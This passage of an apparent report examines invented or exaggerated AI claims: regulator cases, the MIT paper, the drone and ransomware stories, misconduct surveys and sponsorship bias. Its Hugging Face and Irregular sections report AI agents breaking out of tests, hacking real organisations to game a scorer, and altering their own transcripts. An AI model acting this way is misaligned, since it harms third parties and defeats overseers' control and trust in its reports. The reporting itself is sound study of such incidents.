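To measure the effect, they trained three copies of a model with different amounts of LMArena data and compared them with an older Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. The copy with no LMArena data won 23.5% of its comparisons. The copy that got 70% of its training examples from LMArena won 49.9%, but it scored 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, slightly below the 66.5% scored by the copy with no LMArena data.

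LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment did not show a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues had noted a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the leaderboard. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on the site's questions, so the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is still uncertain.

### Regulators' cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, says that companies need evidence for their claims about AI. It can therefore act against a company that claims a performance figure without good evidence, even if the company didn't invent any data.

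Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content (a coin toss would get 50%). Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. A detector trained that way could do well on essays and badly on other kinds of text, so the 98% figure could have come from a real test and still be false as a general claim. The FTC later finalised an order that forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence".

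The security company Evolv sells AI-powered scanners to schools and other customers. The FTC accused it of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting, because a setting that catches more knives also stops more people carrying harmless objects.

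Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv denied wrongdoing. The company settled in late 2024 through the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The proposed terms would bar Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let some schools cancel their contracts.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, or for its claim that the software was among the most accurate on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC put the number at about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Tests by NIST, the US standards agency, also undermined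 the company's claims, according to the same article. The FTC later finalised an order against IntelliVision.

All three companies settled, so no court tried the allegations. The clearest case is the claim about millions of faces, because a company should know roughly how many people are in its training data. A claim of zero bias could have come from carelessness or enthusiasm.

Texas reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces claimed its software produced "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements) at a rate below 0.001% and "severe" ones at a rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. The state's attorney general called these figures "likely inaccurate".

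Rates this low are hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised limit, up to about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. That total doesn't show how many summaries people checked or what they counted as severe.

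According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, the settlement lets Pieces either explain clearly what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid no penalty. It told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its hallucination rate, so whether the rate was false remains in dispute.

The evidence against Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, is much stronger because Cruise admitted to filing a false report. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise reported the accident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, but left out the dragging (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

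Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors postpone prosecution as long as the company keeps to the terms. The regulator had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting.

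The robotaxi had failed to detect the woman underneath it and pulled over with her still trapped. This part of the crash revealed the most about the AI system, and omitting it fits the federal definition of falsification. The omission was in a crash report rather than a test result, but regulators depend on the company for both.

### The MIT materials paper

False results about AI can also come from people who do not sell it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on how an AI tool had affected more than 1,000 researchers at a US company. He reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Nature covered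 the findings. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, but no refereed journal had published it.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt it. They took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The author had not withdrawn the paper from the preprint server arXiv when told to, so MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also said that he was no longer at the university.

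MIT did not say publicly that he had made up the data. It said that student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review, although it described its request to arXiv as a way to reduce "the effects of misconduct". Outsiders know that the university and two well-placed economists have disowned the paper, but not exactly what they found, so the published record does not prove fabrication.

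The paper had been public for about six months by then. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because it was already influencing discussions and projections about AI's effect on science. Anyone who used its figures to forecast how quickly AI would accelerate research may have overestimated the pace, along with any danger that depends on it.

### Dangerous-capability and alignment results

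None of these cases shows a frontier developer (one that builds the most advanced models) inventing the result of a dangerous-capability test or an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 was about how well a chatbot pleased its users, not about a safety test. Anthropic admitted that its sabotage test of Claude Opus 4.6 did not draw out the model's full ability, which makes the test weak but does not mean the result was invented.

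That is only weak evidence that developers do not invent such results. LMArena could compare the two versions of Maverick within days because anyone could download the released one, and independent testers could try Workado's detector. Outsiders can rarely check an in-house bioweapons test this way, so an invented result could go unnoticed for much longer than a misleading leaderboard score.

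## Case records of invented or exaggerated AI threats

False claims can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Developers can gain from this because it makes their products seem capable, and companies that sell protection against AI attacks sell more when customers fear those attacks.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accuses OpenAI of promoting its models by calling them dangerous. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), he traces this practice to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but said it was too risky to release. He thought the risks were overblown, and he could learn little about the model without access to it. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, adds that OpenAI later secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, although that doesn't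 show that the warning attracted the money.

Favourable regulation is another possible motive for exaggerating AI threats. Thickstun says in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI also wants "privileged regulatory status". The newspaper's technology editor, Vishal Mathur, argues that fear of AI encourages rules that could stifle smaller and open-source competitors. Both were criticising OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that its models had hacked another company. OpenAI (2026) said it published its early findings to help defenders understand what AI models could now do.

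Safety groups can also gain from alarm, though Thickstun and Mathur did not direct the charge at them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, the hacking incidents of that summer gave new arguments to people who want AI development paused or ended.

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. Some alarming claims describe events that never happened, such as a military drone killing its operator. Others misdescribe real events, as when researchers labelled ordinary ransomware attacks "AI-driven". In other cases, people largely agree on what happened but dispute what it means. Records can show that an event was invented or misdescribed, but they may not settle disagreements over its meaning.

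### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a UK conference about a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. The drone's task was to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. Hamilton said the drone attacked the operator for repeatedly telling it not to destroy the sites, because its training had rewarded it for destroying them. After it was trained not to attack the operator, he said, it attacked the communication tower the operator was using. The story spread widely on social media and in the press.

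On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to, because the outcome was plausible. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* reached the same conclusion as Full Fact.

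An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, but said Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". That explanation is weaker than Hamilton's own, because the society's original summary, which Willison (2023) quoted before the correction, described "one simulated test". Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force had run, but no evidence for the claim remained once its only source had withdrawn it.

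Nothing suggests that Hamilton meant to deceive anyone. He was warning his audience not to rely too much on AI. But the correction removes most of the story's value as evidence. A simulation would have shown that a trained system turned on its operator, whereas in a thought experiment a person decides how the drone behaves.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from a research programme at MIT's business school, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

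The figure includes every attack by a group with the label, whether or not anyone found signs of AI in that attack. The table shows the paper's 2024 figures and the kind of source it cited for each label.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled? | Source cited for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
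| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's blog |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Web page about one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Security company's report on alleged AI use |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

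The ten groups' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, the number Siegel and colleagues presented as all recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The total therefore appears to leave out every other group and all of 2023, when LockBit alone made 1,151 attacks. If so, 80.83% is eight groups' share of the ten groups' 2024 attacks and would not show how common AI was in ransomware even if every label were correct.

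The labels were also poorly supported. Four groups account for three-quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks, and the sources cited for them are US government advisories. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* that none of these advisories mentions AI. Relabelling LockBit alone would cut the headline figure from 81% to 52%.

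The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that the label seemed to cover any group known to use AI for any purpose, and that the paper never explained how it identified those groups. He had tracked many of them in his job and said that they did not use AI and that some had died out before 2023. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Their objections show that the 80% figure had no support, but do not rule out that some criminals used AI, for example to polish a threatening email.

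Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI system for measuring cyber risk, and the paper urged organisations to adopt AI to manage that risk. Techzine reports that Safe Security funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The title page listed the authors' employers, but many readers probably noticed only MIT's name. The paper's arithmetic is bad regardless of these interests, but they are a good reason to check the paper closely.

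Few people seem to have checked the statistic at first. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". After criticism that autumn, MIT Sloan took down the paper containing the statistic and said it was updating it. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that companies could prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it". The last point is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places. The withdrawal did not establish misconduct, and critics argued that the paper lacked evidence for labelling the attacks as AI-powered, not that anyone had invented attacks.

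A similar mistake led to reports of the "first AI-powered ransomware". The software was a prototype from New York University, but a researcher at the security company ESET wrongly thought that criminals were using it, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*.

Criminals do use AI, however. UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI becomes a weapon in the cybersecurity arms race* describes how Anthropic's security team caught a lone hacker who had used AI to run an extortion operation that would once have needed a whole gang. SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race* reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented ransomware run by an AI agent. Neither case is evidence for a figure about attacks in 2024.

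### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's solutions. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

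Thickstun accepted that the break-in had happened but called the announcement mainly a public-relations story. Wilkins questioned whether OpenAI's account would stand up to scrutiny. Executives at other AI companies wanted more evidence, and OpenAI promised a technical report after completing a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

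Outsiders already had one good reason to believe the intrusion was real: Hugging Face had detected and announced it before OpenAI took responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, then used the incident to argue for developing AI safety in the open. That position suits his business, but a hosting company has little to gain from inventing a breach of its own security.

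OpenAI then let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

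At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a much broader set. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check could not detect missing messages, because OpenAI had supplied the messages too.

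About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem.

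Some agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any success that broke the rules, although OpenAI had not set up that check. The investigators found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they noticed were all small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Reading transcripts is therefore a less reliable check on a score when the model can tamper with them.

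METR was frank about the other limits of its work:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. That left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
- The investigators could not query the prototype model that was behind most of the activity, or search OpenAI's systems directly.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
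- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors, and they could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

METR also depends on good relations with developers. The investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This pressure would tend to soften a report rather than exaggerate the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

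Even with these limits, the investigation makes it very hard to argue that OpenAI invented the incident. OpenAI would have had to forge over a thousand long transcripts that matched both tens of thousands of messages and the intrusion Hugging Face had seen. Good publicity is also an unlikely motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI it may have broken the law, and that a congressman wanted its chief executive to testify.

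The investigation could not establish why OpenAI chose such dramatic words. The company may have wanted both to impress investors and to inform defenders. Part of its first account also made its security look better than it was. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of its engineers told a conference in August that staff had not realised the models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. Both statements can be true if the team found the activity only after that disclosure, but readers could not have inferred this from the July account.

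People still disagree about what the incident means. The agents' instructions restricted them to one specified weakness in each target, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in anyway. Mathur wrote that the software had automated the discovery of security flaws "as it is supposed to", which doesn't fit this evidence well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

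The 90% figure is not an estimate of how often AI models misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined the board, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Thickstun expects the same technology to make computer systems more secure over time, if defenders also have it. Both views include predictions that the July transcripts cannot confirm.

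### A contractor's misconfigured tests

Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude models in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement. Willison (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and that the break-ins involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

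The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, is inaccurate. The hacking was real, but Claude did not have to break out of anything because Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had mistakenly left the models with internet access. The models had instructions to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

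Meta traced an incident of its own to the same contractor, Irregular. A model told to hack a made-up company had hacked a real one whose website used the same name. OpenAI disclosed a very similar case from Irregular's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an anonymous source who said the models had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, "misconfigured" makes the problem sound more like a technical slip than it was. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

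These incidents are good evidence of poor containment and of the models' hacking skills. They are weaker evidence that a model will defy its instructions, because a model that mistakes a real company for a fictional one may think it is following them. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests and recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It said these actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate cases. Its researchers were not sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

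## Surveys and sponsorship studies: how common false results are

Researchers have studied undetected false results by surveying scientists confidentially about their own conduct and by comparing studies paid for by a product's maker with studies paid for by others. Nearly all of this work concerns universities and medicine.

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) reports that estimates based on discovered cases vary enormously. The US government had confirmed fraud by about one scientist in 100,000 by one count, or one in 10,000 by another. At one biology journal, 8 of 800 submitted papers contained improperly manipulated images. After routine audits of clinical data between 1977 and 1990, the FDA found 2% of investigators guilty of serious misconduct. These figures are for different things, but they tend to be higher where someone looked for misconduct instead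 of waiting for a complaint. The FDA's 2% is a better guide to ordinary practice than its 71% rejection rate at IBT.

### Admissions and reports about colleagues

Fanelli combined the results of 18 surveys, most of them American. In the seven that asked scientists about their own conduct, 1.97% admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). In the twelve that asked about colleagues, 14.12% knew of someone who had done so (9.91% to 19.72%). Up to 33.7% of scientists admitted to at least one lesser offence, known as a questionable research practice, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling.

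The gap between the 2% of scientists who admit falsifying data and the 14% who report a colleague doing so could arise even if everyone answered honestly, because several colleagues can report the same case. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 scientists have falsified data, and a different group of seven colleagues knows about each one. Then 20 scientists (2%) would admit to falsification, and 140 (14%) would report a colleague.

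One survey reduced this problem by questioning only one researcher per department about the previous three years. The share who had seen fabrication or falsification fell to 5.2%, although one person will not know everything that happens in a department. People may also judge colleagues more harshly than themselves. In one study, 24% of the cases respondents described did not meet the US federal definition of misconduct.

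Surveys probably undercount falsification because scientists' careers depend on a reputation for honesty. Someone who has falsified data may deny it or ignore the survey, and hardly anyone would confess to a fraud they had not committed. Among research trainees at one Californian university, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data if it helped them get funding or a publication. Some of those who were willing may never have done it, but the gap is large enough that 4.9% looks low.

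The wording of survey questions also affects how many people admit to misconduct. When Fanelli counted only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the admission rate fell to 1.06%. *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a survey of 70 academics in eastern Uganda, shows the same effect. Only one admitted to having "falsified data", but 14 admitted to at least one specific act that the survey classed as falsification. These acts included changing data before or after analysis, which can be legitimate.

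These percentages are shares of scientists, not of results, so a scientist who falsified one figure in a thirty-year career counts the same as one who invents every dataset. For questionable practices, the share of researchers who have used them seems to be much larger than the share of results affected. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* found that many researchers in all fields had used such practices, but not systematically.

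### How randomised response protects the respondent

Randomised response is a way of asking an embarrassing question so that nobody can tell what an individual's answer means. In one common version, each respondent privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads must answer "yes", and those who get tails must answer honestly.

Suppose 1,000 researchers do this and 8% of them have falsified data. About 500 get heads and say yes. Of the 500 who get tails, 40 say yes because it is true. The survey team counts 540 yeses, subtracts the 500 it expects from heads, and divides the remaining 40 by the 500 expected tails to get 8%. The team cannot tell who falsified data, because about 85% of the people who said yes have not falsified any.

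This method gives a less precise estimate. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error in this example is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with less than 2 for a direct question.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports on the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which used randomised response for its questions on fabrication and falsification. An outside polling company emailed 63,778 addresses, did not store respondents' IP addresses, and gave the researchers only anonymous data. People from every academic field responded, and 6,813 completed the survey. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where the team could calculate it.

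Respondents answered questions about the previous three years. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data (2.9% to 5.7%), 4.2% had falsified data (2.8% to 5.6%), and 8.3% had done one or both (6.2% to 10.3%). When asked directly, 51.3% said they frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, most commonly not submitting valid negative studies for publication (17.5%). Lex Bouter, who co-led the survey, told Times Higher Education that such practices might do more total harm than outright misconduct because they occur so often (*Half of academics admit to ‘questionable’ research practices*, 2022).

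Respondents who thought reviewers were likely to catch questionable practices were less likely to have fabricated or falsified data. The survey can't show that fear of detection kept them honest, since honest people may trust reviewers more.

*Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) asked about the same length of time as the Dutch survey but put the questions directly. Of roughly 7,100 respondents, 12 admitted to fabrication and 19 to falsification. The Dutch survey's estimated rates are about 25 and 16 times as high.

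| Survey | Method | Fabrication or falsification | Questionable practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, own conduct | 7 surveys combined | 1.97% | Up to 33.7% |
| Fanelli, colleagues' conduct | 12 surveys combined | 14.12% | Up to 72% |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | Randomised response for misconduct | 8.3% for either | 51.3%, frequently |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Direct questions | 0.2% and 0.3% | 40%, at least once |

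Kaiser and colleagues leave open whether the survey methods or the two countries' research cultures explain the gap. Culture seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the two countries' figures for questionable practices are much closer. If Norwegians lied more when asked directly, the Dutch figure is more accurate. But randomised response can also produce reports of misconduct that never happened.

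Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested ways of asking people about cheating by first giving them a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 people online to play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus, which players could claim dishonestly. In one game the researchers could see each roll and identify the cheats, while in the other they could estimate the number of cheats by comparing claimed wins with the one in six expected from honest players. The researchers then asked players whether they had cheated, either directly or through one of three versions of randomised response.

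No version did better than direct questioning overall. Two failed to reduce misreporting. The third got more cheats to confess but also led to false confessions, probably because some people misunderstood the instructions. False confessions distort the estimate most when real misconduct is rare. If 95% of respondents are innocent and 4% of those give the wrong answer by mistake, the estimate rises by nearly four percentage points, which is almost as large as the Dutch figure for fabrication. Errors can also lower the estimate, such as when people who get heads refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession.

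Höglinger and Jann acknowledge that an earlier review, mostly of interviews and paper questionnaires, found that randomised response gave more accurate answers on average. Newer online studies have been less encouraging, and the Dutch survey was online. Its figure of 8.3% for respondents who had fabricated or falsified data is almost the sum of its separate figures for fabrication and falsification, so hardly anyone seems to have done both. That looks odd, because a person who invents data would presumably be readier than most to alter it. Confused respondents could produce this pattern, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true overlap could be larger.

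A true rate somewhere between the Norwegian and Dutch figures seems most likely, which still leaves a very wide range.

### Machine-learning researchers

No comparable survey of machine-learning or AI safety researchers is known. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommended one, citing a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. It said that such a study "could easily be conducted in machine learning".

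Researchers have looked for faults in published papers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work that found frequent data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and inflates the score. It also describes a check for inconsistent numbers, which works because many performance measures are mathematically related. For example, a medical classifier's overall accuracy must lie between its accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy ones. A paper that reports an impossible combination contains an error, but this check can't determine whether the error was deliberate.

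### Who pays for the study

Comparing studies by funder does not rely on researchers admitting misconduct. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

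Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the usual quality checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who checked only these features would have missed the bias.

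The review is inconclusive on side effects, the closest equivalent to an AI safety result. It found only four relevant papers, and it estimates that sponsors report favourable safety results 1.37 times as often as other researchers. The confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsors might report them about a third less often or nearly three times as often.

One weakness of the comparison is that companies may choose to fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants or antipsychotics that had different funders. The drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

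Across Oostrom's whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank when she added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require pre-registration, a public record of each trial made before it starts. She found no sign that sponsors gained their advantage through trial length, dose or choice of patients, although they could have used features she could not observe. Data manipulation could explain part of the remaining gap.

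### Favourable conclusions without invented data

Sponsors can influence a study from the framing of its question to the "spin" in its conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). One of the simplest ways is to choose what the drug is compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. Such a trial can be run and reported honestly without showing whether a competitor's drug works better.

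A sponsor can also bias a trial through the dose of the rival drug, even if the data are accurate. Too low a dose makes the drug look ineffective, and too high a dose makes its side effects look worse.

Sponsors can also choose which outcomes to report. Writing in the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson describes a Swedish study of 42 antidepressant trials. The companies had planned their analyses in advance, but ignored those plans and presented whichever analysis most favoured their drug. In trials of the painkiller rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment, the sponsor claimed there were no excess deaths by leaving out deaths in the two weeks after patients stopped taking the drug. Its internal analysis, which it concealed from the FDA, had shown excess deaths. This goes beyond choosing favourable outcomes and fits the federal definition of falsification.

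Jefferson also cites a review of how published papers report side effects. A reader who relied only on the published papers would have missed between 43% and 100% of the side effects, with a median of 64%. Reviewers could discover this because fuller reports of the same trials existed.

Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the measured effect. In animal studies of cholesterol-lowering statins, researchers without industry funding found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Companies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 94.7% of their studies compared with 75.0% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want an accurate measurement, even if it later presents the results favourably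 in public.

### AI developers testing their own products

AI developers have most of the same opportunities. They can compare a new model with a weak predecessor, choose which safety tests to publish, or leave out an unfavourable run. Too little elicitation has much the same effect as too low a dose. As with statins, a developer may want accurate results for its own decisions and still present them favourably to outsiders.

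Involving other funders may help, but probably not enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Pre-registration looks more promising, since Oostrom's evidence suggests it reduces selective publication. For AI, a developer would have to list its planned tests publicly before running them and then account for every one.

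The percentages from drug studies can't be applied directly to AI. Drug companies almost always want their product to appear effective, whereas an AI developer can gain from either a high or a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Company-funded drug trials can also be compared with independent ones, but many in-house tests of dangerous abilities have no independent counterpart.

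The surveys are also an uncertain guide to AI testing. A university researcher can often falsify a dataset alone, while a developer's tests usually involve several people and automatic logs, which should make fabrication harder to hide. But if a team depends on a product launch, its members may all want the same result. Surveys of staff also can't count results that a model falsified without their knowledge.

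Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety evaluations are fabricated, falsified or selectively reported. To measure this, auditors would need a complete list of evaluations, including unpublished ones, and the original transcripts for a random sample of them. Even if they checked 100 evaluations and found nothing false, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

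## Theory and a field experiment: when falsification pays and who should pay the auditor

The inspection game, a model from game theory, can show when a developer would gain from falsifying a safety result. In this game, one side may break a rule and the other has limited means of checking. Researchers have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The basic model assumes an honest inspector. A field experiment in India tested what happens when auditors depend on the companies they inspect, and whether a different arrangement makes them more truthful.

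### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer's model has failed a safety test, and the developer can either report the failure or falsify a pass. An undetected false pass leaves the developer g better off than an honest report would, and a detected one leaves it b worse off. An inspector checks the result with probability q, and a check detects a false pass with probability s, so the overall chance of detection is qs.

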